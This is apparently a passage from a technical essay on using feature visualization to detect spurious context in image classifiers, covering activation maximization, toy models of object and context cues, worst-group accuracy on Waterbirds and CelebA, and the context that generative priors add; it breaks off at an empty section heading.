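# Feature visualization as a tool for finding spurious context in what a model has learned

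## What does it mean for a model's concept to include its usual context?

Feature visualization is a family of techniques for studying what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher makes or selects inputs that produce a strong response in that part. For image models, the inputs are usually synthetic pictures that an optimization procedure builds up from noise. Some researchers hope to audit models this way, because if a model treats an object's usual surroundings as part of the object, those surroundings may appear in the picture.

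Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe the best-known example in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to raise a network's response for a chosen class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. They suggested that the resulting pictures might show whether the network had learned the right features of a class. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but its colour and size don't matter. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached to lift them.

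Their explanation was tentative: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They didn't report how many training photographs showed dumbbells with and without arms, or whether removing the arm from a photograph lowered the dumbbell score. The pictures therefore support a plausible hypothesis about the network, but they don't measure how much its answers depend on arms.

### What the labels leave open

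An image classifier is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The pixels pass through a stack of layers, each made up of many small detectors. The number a detector produces for a given image is its activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes a neuron, which is one detector at one position in the image, from a channel, which is the same detector applied at every position. "Unit" is a loose term for whichever part is being examined, including a class output or a combination of neurons.

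At the end, the classifier gives each class a raw score, the logit. In a typical network the logit of class $k$ for image $x$ is a weighted sum of the activations $\phi_j(x)$ in the last layer before the output, plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

A further step turns the logits into probabilities. Training repeatedly runs labelled photographs through this calculation and adjusts the parameters so that the right class gets a higher probability. Each label applies to the whole photograph, so it doesn't indicate that the class refers to the iron rather than the arm.

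Suppose a classifier's last layer has one unit that responds to dumbbells and one that responds to arms, each with activation 1 when the thing is present and 0 otherwise, and that every dumbbell photograph in the training set shows an arm, while no other photograph does. Weights of 5 on the dumbbell unit and 0 on the arm unit give every dumbbell photograph a dumbbell logit of 5. So do weights of 3 and 2, or 0 and 5. The three classifiers make identical predictions on the training set, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would separate them. But on a photograph of a dumbbell on a rack with nobody near it, their logits are 5, 3 and 0.

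The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such a setting underspecified because several features each allow perfect accuracy on the training set, so the data don't determine which one the model should use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a learning problem is inherently underspecified whenever a model has more parameters than there are training examples, as many modern networks do. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates these alternative solutions by training several models on one dataset so that each learns different predictive features.

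When several solutions fit the training data, ordinary training finds only one, and how easy each is to learn strongly affects which one it finds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder image, such as a car or a truck. When digit and vehicle matched in every training example, the trained network relied only on the digit and scored 0% on the worst mismatched combination.

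### Representation, reliance and harm

An auditor who finds an arm in a feature visualization of "dumbbell" might claim that the model represents arms, that it relies on them, or that this reliance does harm. Each claim needs different evidence.

The weakest sense in which a model's concept can include its context is that the model represents that context. A model represents a cue if its activations carry information about the cue, and the usual test is to train a simple classifier to read the cue off the activations. Even cues that are irrelevant to the model's task can pass this test. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks to classify one feature of an image, such as shape, while another, such as texture, was unrelated to the label. The irrelevant feature became harder to decode than in an untrained network, but decoding was still more accurate than chance. Finding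 a cue inside a model therefore shows rather little about how the model makes decisions.

Reliance is a claim about the output. It is the amount by which the output changes when someone adds or removes the cue and holds everything else fixed, including the object. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, write the average version as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\right]$$

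where $I$ is an image, $f$ the classifier's output, and $C$ is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The $do$ marks an intervention: somebody puts the arm in or takes it out, rather than sorting existing photographs into those with arms and those without. Sorting isn't good enough because photographs of unattended dumbbells tend to differ in other ways too (they might be catalogue shots on white paper, say). In the toy case above, the classifier with weights 3 and 2 has a reliance of 2 on arms, in units of the logit. Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually occur together. If editing out the cars leaves the "bicycle" score where it was, the model doesn't rely on cars, however strong the correlation in the data.

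A model can represent a cue without relying on it. Kirichenko and colleagues take a trained network, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicts the label. As *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes, this cannot make the cue less decodable from the activations below that layer, but it does change how much the cue contributes to the prediction. In the toy case, the arm unit still responds to arms, but its weight drops to zero.

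Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) returned to the dumbbells in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced a method called TCAV. TCAV uses example pictures of a concept to find a direction in activation space that represents it. The concept's score for a class is the share of that class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class logit. Using 30 search-engine pictures per concept, they found that "arms" was more important to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried, which they described as quantitative confirmation of the 2015 finding.

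The TCAV result for arms is better evidence than the pictures alone, but it doesn't measure how much the network relies on arms, because TCAV tests a small change in the network's activations rather than removing an arm from a photograph. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Flipping a bar's colour didn't change the prediction, which showed that the network had learned to ignore colour, yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. The result for arms could be misleading in a similar way, though nothing shows that it is.

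The arm also doesn't have to be the main cue in other models. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five multimodal models, which take both images and text, on the dumbbell class, using candidate cues that GPT-4 suggested. The strongest cues were a kettlebell, a yoga block, a fitness tracker and floor tiles.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) distinguish correlated features, which often appear with a class, from spurious ones, which the classifier has learned to associate with it, and harmful ones, which are enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. For example, a feeder is visible in about 15% of the "hummingbird" training images, and several classifiers labelled photographs of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". They add that a harmful feature may not lower accuracy on the usual test set. Harm in this sense describes the classifier's behaviour,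 and whether it causes problems in practice depends on where the classifier is used. A camera pointed at a garden feeder, for instance, would keep recording hummingbirds when none were there.

### When context is legitimate evidence

Whether snow counts as spurious context depends on the label. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) removed units from a scene classifier one at a time and measured the damage. The four units that mattered most to "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Hardly anyone would call that a fault, since a ski resort is more or less made of those things. But snow behind a husky is a standard example of a spurious cue. The network may be doing the same sort of thing in both cases, but people consider snow part of what "ski resort" means and not part of what "husky" means.

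One way to separate a concept from its usual context is to ask what is part of the object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition and spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in pictures of band-aids. They had five crowd workers judge each feature and took the majority answer. By this rule, the arm is clearly spurious for "dumbbell".

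Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, think that calling part of an image irrelevant involves an unstated choice. In ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train many of these classifiers, a typical picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, shows an angler posing with the catch. The angler counts as irrelevant because ImageNet has no "angler" class, though the angler surely mattered to whoever took the photograph. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 44% the reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it (some papers gave more than one reason). Only 12 papers used the causal definition that is standard in statistics.

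These reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of detecting abusive comments. Mentions of minority groups do correlate with abuse, and the correlation is stable, so a filter that relies on it may remain accurate on new data. But it will also penalize harmless comments that mention those groups.

Whether the arm in a model's concept of "dumbbell" is a spurious cue depends on the model's intended use, which a picture of the concept can't show. The arm is spurious for software that counts dumbbells on a warehouse rack, but it is good evidence for a search tool that finds photographs of people exercising. The person who sets the task therefore has to decide the intended use before an audit can determine whether the cue is spurious. This doesn't make the judgment arbitrary, because once the use is fixed, whether and how often the cue and the object will appear without each other is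 a factual question.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

To test an audit method, researchers need models with a known weakness. Two test cases have become standard, both in the form that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave them.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, with 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

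The other task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the cue is gender, since few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Unlike a background, this cue has no single location in the image, and nobody can cut it out and paste in another. Singla and Feizi warn that their method, which combines heatmaps with optimized images, might miss non-spatial cues such as gender.

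Average accuracy hides the problem in both. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so in a test set with the same mix a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose about one point. The usual remedy is worst-group accuracy. Split the test images into groups $g$ by label and cue together, which gives four groups in each task, compute the accuracy within each, and report the lowest:

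$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)=y\right]$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$, and the sum counts the correct answers. For models with standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

A group's low score can indicate reliance on context but doesn't measure it, because the group's objects may also be hard to recognize. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this reliance directly on Waterbirds. They trained models on versions of the dataset with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, then tested each model on ordinary test images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

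| Training birds on their matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Their 73.8% is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% for the same 95% split, but the figure varies a lot with training details. With the background removed, all three models recognize birds about equally well. So the models in the lower rows had learned what birds look like, and most of their errors came from the background overriding the bird.

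Both tasks are still in use. On Waterbirds, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, reaches 75.3% average and 47.2% worst-group accuracy without training on the task. Methods that use group labels have nearly closed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists two with worst-group accuracy of about 92%. Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. When only model size varied, the larger model more often had the lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

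Success on one benchmark also doesn't reliably predict success on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that Waterbirds and CelebA both pass their checks for a meaningful test, yet the best repair method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

Auditors have three kinds of tools for finding cues like these. Feature visualization makes or selects inputs that strongly activate a chosen unit, and the auditor looks for the cue in them. An attribution method marks the parts of a single input that influenced the output, often as a heatmap. Counterfactual images are pairs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the cue, so the difference between the model's two outputs measures its reliance on the cue for that pair.

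## How does activation maximization draw a concept, and when will context appear in it?

Activation maximization, the procedure behind most feature visualizations, swaps the roles of training: the network's parameters stay fixed, and an optimizer adjusts the pixels of one image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, trace it to work by Erhan, Bengio and others in 2009. The task is to find the image

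$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \left[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's response to image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for images that don't look like photographs, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With $\lambda$ at zero, only the unit's response matters. As $\lambda$ grows, the picture depends more on $R$ and less on the network.

### From noise to a picture

The optimizer usually starts from random noise. It computes a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much $f$ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network yields all of these numbers at once. Every pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the response and lowers the penalty:

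$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are chosen by trial and error, and the loop runs for hundreds or thousands of steps. The response has many peaks, so the procedure reaches a local maximum, which may not be the highest.

Without the penalty, the resulting image is usually unrecognizable. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a network classifies as "bell pepper" but that looks like coloured static to a person. One reason is that a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels contains about 155,000 adjustable numbers, and changing each one slightly in the direction that raises the score adds up to a large increase. Training on photographs does little to prevent this, because photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images. *Feature Visualization* gives a second reason,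 which is that many layers in the network skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, leaving a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The article describes this explanation as partial.

The simplest penalties target properties that static has and photographs lack. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the sum of squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours. Another common choice is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

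$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

Total variation is very high for static and almost zero for a clear sky. Blurring the image slightly at every step reduces noise, much as penalizing total variation does, but it also removes real edges.

With random shifts, the program moves the image a few pixels sideways, turns it slightly or changes its size before each step. Static that depends on the exact position of each pixel loses its effect when the image moves, while a dumbbell shifted by two pixels is still a dumbbell. *Feature Visualization* made its pictures over 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

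The last part of the method is a change of coordinates. The optimizer adjusts the strengths of waves that together make up the image, from broad light-dark gradients (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies), rather than individual pixels. The image is $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$, where $z$ holds the wave strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them into pixels, and the weights $w$ boost the low frequencies. This lets a single optimization step change a large shape. The new coordinates don't move the peaks of $f$, but they may lead the optimizer to a different one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether they only speed up the search or also act as a hidden penalty.

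The recipe works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that on a vision transformer, fine grain came back however many random transformations they added. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each of the waves that make up the image at its average over real photographs, so the optimizer can only shift the waves. This also fixes the image's total contrast, so the optimizer can't leave the area around the object blank. Fel and colleagues therefore add a transparency map that fades out regions where the gradient stayed small.

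Even then, the pictures can be hard to read. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), four people looked at MACO pictures for 100 internal features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The average rating was 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 4.

### Logit or probability

To draw a whole class, an auditor can maximize either the probability that the classifier gives the class or its logit, the score before softmax. Most researchers use the logit. Simonyan and colleagues give the standard reason, which is that the probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, so the picture may mainly reflect evidence against those classes. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from logits, but suggests that the probability may be harder to optimize.

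The formula for the gradient supports that second explanation. If $s_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $f_j$ the logit of class $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} = s_k\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

With a thousand classes, $s_k$ may be around 0.001 for an image of noise, and this factor shrinks every step to almost nothing. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues recommend maximizing the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor and keeps the bracketed term.

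The choice between maximizing the logit and the log-probability affects which context appears. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made to maximize the "hartebeest" logit will probably also excite "impala", a similar antelope. The same should happen with shared surroundings. Suppose an arm raises the "dumbbell" and "barbell" logits equally. Maximizing the dumbbell logit favours drawing the arm. For the log-probability, the bracket above is a weighted average of differences between the dumbbell's gradient and those of the other classes, and the arm cancels out of the difference between dumbbell and barbell. Once all the other classes have negligible probability, adding more arm gains nothing. One network can therefore produce a logit picture with a clear arm and a log-probability picture with a faint one. An auditor should use the logit picture to find what raises a class's score and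 the log-probability picture to find what separates the class from its closest rivals.

### Causes and correlates

It is easy to collect the photographs that excite a unit most, but they may not show what the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose top photographs all show a bird on a branch. These photographs can't settle whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. Optimization seems able to, because if branch pixels have no effect on the unit, their gradient is zero and nothing pushes the optimizer to draw a branch. *Feature Visualization* claims that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) go further and treat the picture as establishing a causal link, because everything in it got there by making the neuron fire more.

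That is right for an image that starts as noise and follows only the gradient of $f$, but nobody can read those images. When a penalty $R$ is added, its gradient also changes the pixels. If $R$ is lower for dumbbells with arms than for dumbbells without them, the optimizer will draw arms even for a network that ignores arms. A penalty built from a large collection of photographs can have this effect, but a smoothness penalty can't, because it contains no information about which objects appear together. The arms in the 2015 dumbbell pictures therefore probably did come from the network.

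*Feature Visualization* orders the methods by how strongly they constrain the picture, from no constraint, through smoothness penalties and random shifts, to learned models of what photographs look like. Weakly constrained pictures avoid misleading correlations but have less to do with the images a network processes in use. Stronger constraints make the pictures realistic but bring the misleading correlations back. Searching a dataset is more constrained still, since the auditor sees only real images, in which a concept often appears with its usual context, such as a bird on a branch.

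In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as they do for a set of real photographs. The results are much easier to recognize than earlier ones. But they point out that if the animals in the photographs stand on grass, this matching encourages grass to appear even in the picture of a unit that detects part of an animal's face. To counter this, they weight each activation by an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit's response. Whether this removes the grass depends partly on how good that estimate is.

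Even a weak penalty acts as an assumption about what images are like. Zhou and colleagues show that maximizing $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is equivalent to picking the most probable image from a distribution proportional to $\exp(f(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The picture reflects both the unit's response and that assumption. Total variation, for instance, penalizes grass or rippling water, which change from pixel to pixel, more heavily than an arm with smooth skin and two long edges. A textured background could therefore fade from the picture because of the penalty rather than anything the network learned.

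The most probable image can also be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence, and ordinary ones have about 600 heads. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about optimized images, which they call "super-stimuli". These images produce an extreme response but aren't representative of the images that excite the unit in practice. A cue's prominence in an optimized image is therefore a poor guide to its importance in ordinary photographs.

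### A toy model with an object and a context

If the penalty is harmless and the optimizer finds the true maximum, two numbers are enough to work out what an auditor can conclude. Let $o \ge 0$ be how strongly the object appears in an image and $c \ge 0$ how strongly the context does, with $o^2 + c^2 \le 1$. This limit stands in for the penalty because an image has limited contrast, and contrast used for the arm isn't available for the dumbbell. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) imposes a similar limit on real images by holding the sum of squared pixel values fixed.

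First, suppose the score is a weighted sum of object and context, $f = 3o + c$, so the object counts three times as much. The highest-scoring input of length 1 points in the same direction as the weights (3, 1), so it is about (0.95, 0.32) and scores 3.16. Context appears only faintly in this optimized picture, contributing a tenth of the score. It contributes more in an ordinary photograph with $o = c = 0.7$, where it accounts for 0.7 of the total 2.8, or a quarter. The optimized picture therefore understates the role of context.

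The gap gets worse when the context is made up of many small cues. If the network has ten cues, each with weight 1, and the limit on the sum of all the squares stays the same, the highest-scoring picture has the object at 0.69 and each cue at 0.23. Together the cues supply more than half of the score, though each is fainter than the single cue was.

Next, suppose either the object or the context is enough to produce a high score: $f = \max(3o, 2c)$. The best input is (1, 0), which scores 3 and contains no context. Yet an image of the context alone still scores 2. If the strongest rival class scores 1.5 on that image, the classifier will report an object that isn't there, like the classifiers that labelled an empty feeder "hummingbird". This kind of harmful cue matters a great deal to an auditor, but the visualization does not show it.

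Finally, suppose the network requires both object and context, with $f = \min(3o, 3c)$. The best input is about (0.71, 0.71), with a score of 2.12, so object and context appear equally. Removing either reduces the score to zero. The additive network $f = 1.5o + 1.5c$ produces the same picture with the same top score, but removing the context only halves its score.

| Response $f$ | Best input $(o, c)$ | Top score | Object alone | Context alone |
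|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3o + c$ | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |
| $\max(3o, 2c)$ | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| $\min(3o, 3c)$ | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.5o + 1.5c$ | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $3o$ | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $3o - 2c$ | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Such combinations are plausible, since Olah and colleagues found small circuits in an image classifier that behave like the logical operations AND and OR. In one circuit, separate groups of neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later neuron responds to either.

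So if context appears in an image optimized from noise under a weak penalty, adding it probably raised the response, at least in that image. This evidence is a good reason to test the cue, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in photographs or whether the object alone is enough to produce a strong response.

The absence of context from the picture supports a much weaker conclusion than its presence. Three of the networks in the table produce the same picture of a bare object, but context affects their scores differently. It has no effect in one, can substitute for the object in another, and lowers the class score in the third. Missing context rules out only a cue that would have raised the score further with the object already present, by enough to justify its share of the contrast.

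In the network $3o - 2c$, the cue $c$ counts against the class, so it cannot appear in a picture that maximizes the class score. If it did, removing it would raise the score, and the picture wouldn't be a maximum. Such cues can still cause errors. A classifier trained on Waterbirds might miss a duck in a bamboo forest because bamboo lowers the "waterbird" score, but a picture that maximizes that score would contain no bamboo. Olah and colleagues describe the same arrangement on a small scale, where neurons that detect curves receive negative input from detectors of curves bending the opposite way.

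An auditor can look for negative cues by minimizing the logit instead, or by maximizing the rival class. For $3o - 2c$, minimizing gives (0, 1), the context by itself. Minimizing works less well for neurons inside a network, because many of them output zero whenever their total input is negative. The gradient is then zero too, so the optimizer can't make progress unless it minimizes the total input rather than the output.

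### One picture, one facet

The trouble with $\max(3o, 2c)$ arises more generally because a unit may respond to several quite different kinds of image, known as its facets, and a single picture shows only one of them. Running the optimizer again from different noise may not reveal the others. Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that different random starts often converge to similar images in real networks. Rerunning would work in the toy model, where any start with $2c > 3o$ climbs towards the context. If the starting points are spread evenly, that is about 37% of them.

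Cadena and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example from the visual cortex. A "complex cell" responds to stripes of a certain width and direction, wherever the light and dark bands fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bands, but it is slightly stronger at one position than at the others. They optimized six images, and four ended at that position. Anyone who saw only those four would conclude that the cell needs the bands in a particular place, and would miss its main property, which is that it responds to them in any position.

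Their solution is to optimize a batch of images together and add a term for how different the images are:

$$L = \sum_i f(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first sum is the unit's response to each image, the second favours natural-looking images, and the last is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so no two can be near-copies. The strength of this diversity term, $\lambda$, was set to the largest value that kept the average response above 80% of the maximum for the complex cell, and above 90% for real networks. For one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, the smallest distance at least doubled, and in some units grew a hundredfold, while the response fell by no more than 10%. A network with random weights had much less of this flexibility, so the trained network had learned it.

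*Feature Visualization* used a similar term, which corrected a false impression of one neuron. The single picture for that neuron showed the top of a dog's head, with eyes, so the eyes looked like part of what the neuron detects. The diverse pictures all had fur, but some had no eyes, which showed that the eyes were optional. In the dataset, the neuron also responded to a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

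A diversity term is a flawed way to find hidden context because it can add context to a picture even when the network ignores it. In the toy model, suppose we want two pictures that are as different as possible, with an average score of at least 90% of the maximum. For $\max(3o, 2c)$, these are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The second picture contains plenty of context, but the context contributes nothing to its score, and the network $3o$, which ignores context, gives the same two pictures. If we lower the threshold to 80%, the second picture becomes (0, 1) for $\max(3o, 2c)$ and (0.6, 0.8) for $3o$. Context now dominates the second picture for both networks, although only $\max(3o, 2c)$ responds to it. *Feature Visualization* warns that, in practice, the pressure to make pictures different can add unrelated things, such as eyes. The diversity term weakens the causal argument in the same way a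 strong penalty does, because some of what appears is there to satisfy the extra term. An auditor can still check by erasing the context from the second picture and seeing whether the score drops.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) changed the starting image. They used the network's activations to sort the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters of similar images. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and ran activation maximization from that blurry average instead of from noise. The resulting images varied widely within a class. "Grocery store" gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. "Movie theater" gave both the seats inside and the façade at night.

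Their method also produced a lot of context, but the starting image makes this evidence harder to weigh. When they drew "milk can" from an ordinary start, they got a milk can with no relevant setting. When they used the same network and class but started from an averaged photograph with a blurry brown surface in it, they got a milk can on a table. They took such pictures as a sign that networks learn the context of objects as well as a few distinguishing features. But they also suggested that the optimizer may simply be recovering photographs still faintly visible in the average.

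The toy model shows how context from the starting image could survive optimization. Suppose optimization for the network $3o$ starts from (0.5, 0.5), a blurry mixture of object and context. The gradient increases $o$ and leaves $c$ unchanged, so the image moves to (0.87, 0.5), where it reaches the limit on contrast. The context starts to decrease only after that, so an optimizer that stops early leaves it in the image even though it doesn't affect the activation. If context was already in the starting image, its presence in the final image is therefore weak evidence that the network responds to it.

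Context that the optimizer adds is better evidence of what a model has learned than context already in the starting image. When Nguyen and colleagues started the optimization for "fishing reel" from a photograph of a fish on grass, the optimizer drew more fish and no reels. This suggests that fish raise the reel score, at least near that starting point.

Multifaceted visualization has other limits. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, and some starting images don't produce a new facet. For example, a photograph of a stuffed pepper turned into a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the network never learned to associate the stuffing with the class, and that whole peppers are so common that the optimizer drifts towards them from almost any starting image. Either explanation would produce the same picture, but only the first would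 mean that the network ignores stuffing.

A cue that can replace the object is especially likely to be missed, because the clusters come from photographs of the class, and most of those show the object and its context together. In the toy network $\max(3o, 2c)$, optimization that starts with equal amounts of each always climbs to the object peak. To reach the context peak, the auditor would have to start from images of the context alone, such as feeders with no hummingbird. An auditor who already suspects the cue can more simply run the classifier on those images and read off the score.

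## What changes when a generative model draws the picture?

A starting photograph can add context that the audited network doesn't respond to. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, can add far more. When researchers use one for feature visualization, the optimizer adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, and the generator draws the picture. The results are much easier to read than images optimized pixel by pixel. But a generator trained on photographs has learned which things appear together in them, so an arm beside a dumbbell may come from the generator rather than the audited network.

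### Searching inside a generator

An early version of the method comes from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Their generator came out of work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images, a second learns to tell them from photographs, and the first improves by fooling the second. It had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations they produced in a late layer of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. Such a list of activations is called a code. To visualize a unit $h$, they searched for the code

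$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\ \left[\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\right]$$

where $G(y)$ is the image that the generator draws from code $y$ and $\Phi_h$ is the unit's response to that image. The gradient runs from the unit back to the image and then on through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed.

The search settings were chosen to give the best-looking images. No correlation was found between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a recognizable image is not evidence of a strong response.

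When a generator draws the picture, the context in it may come from the generator rather than the classifier. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't show whether the "lawn mower" unit responds to the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a picture synthesized for that unit contains grass, we can be more confident that it does, and their picture did contain grass. This argument works when the optimizer controls every pixel, but with a generator the optimizer can change only the generator's input code. If the numbers that produce a mower also produce grass, the grass will appear whether or not the classifier responds to it. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that with a learned image prior, it may be unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior.

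### How much context the generator can add

The toy model of object and context can be extended to include a generator. Let $o$ and $c$ now measure how far the object and the context exceed their average strength in photographs, so that negative values mean less than usual. Suppose that in the generator's training photographs each has variance 1 and the two have correlation $\rho$, and that the search weighs the classifier's score $f = w_o o + w_c c$ against how improbable the picture is under a normal distribution with that correlation. The best picture is then

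$$o^* \propto w_o + \rho\, w_c \qquad\qquad c^* \propto w_c + \rho\, w_o$$

If the classifier does not use the context, $w_c$ is zero, but the picture still contains $\rho$ units of context for every unit of object. The table compares a generator trained on images where the two nearly always appear together with one trained on images where they mostly appear apart.

| Response $f$ | Context per unit of object, $\rho = 0.9$ | Context per unit of object, $\rho = 0.1$ | Change in score when one unit of context is erased |
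|---|---|---|---|
| $3o$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| $3o + c$ | 0.95 | 0.42 | −1 |
| $3o - 2c$ | 0.58 | −0.61 | +2 |

With $\rho = 0.9$, the classifier that ignores context and the one that uses it give almost the same picture. Context appears even in the third classifier's picture, although it lowers that classifier's score. That couldn't happen in the earlier toy model, where the penalty didn't encode which things go together.

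The problem is worst for the cues an auditor most wants to find. Nguyen and colleagues' generator and the classifier, CaffeNet, were both trained on ImageNet. If dumbbells nearly always appear with arms in ImageNet, the classifier could easily have learned the arm as a cue, and the generator could easily have learned to draw it.

Most newer tools use a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images, so they can draw many more subjects than an ImageNet GAN, but they also have strong associations. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal features of one such generator, used prompts for a white stop sign, an all-black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, and all three came out red. Suppressing the generator's internal feature for red fixed only a minority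 of the images, because features tied to the objects restored the colour. Suppressing three of those as well gave the requested colour in most images. Since the generator drew a red stop sign even when the prompt specified white, a search that gets no signal about arms is unlikely to produce a dumbbell without an arm.

### Pictures without the object

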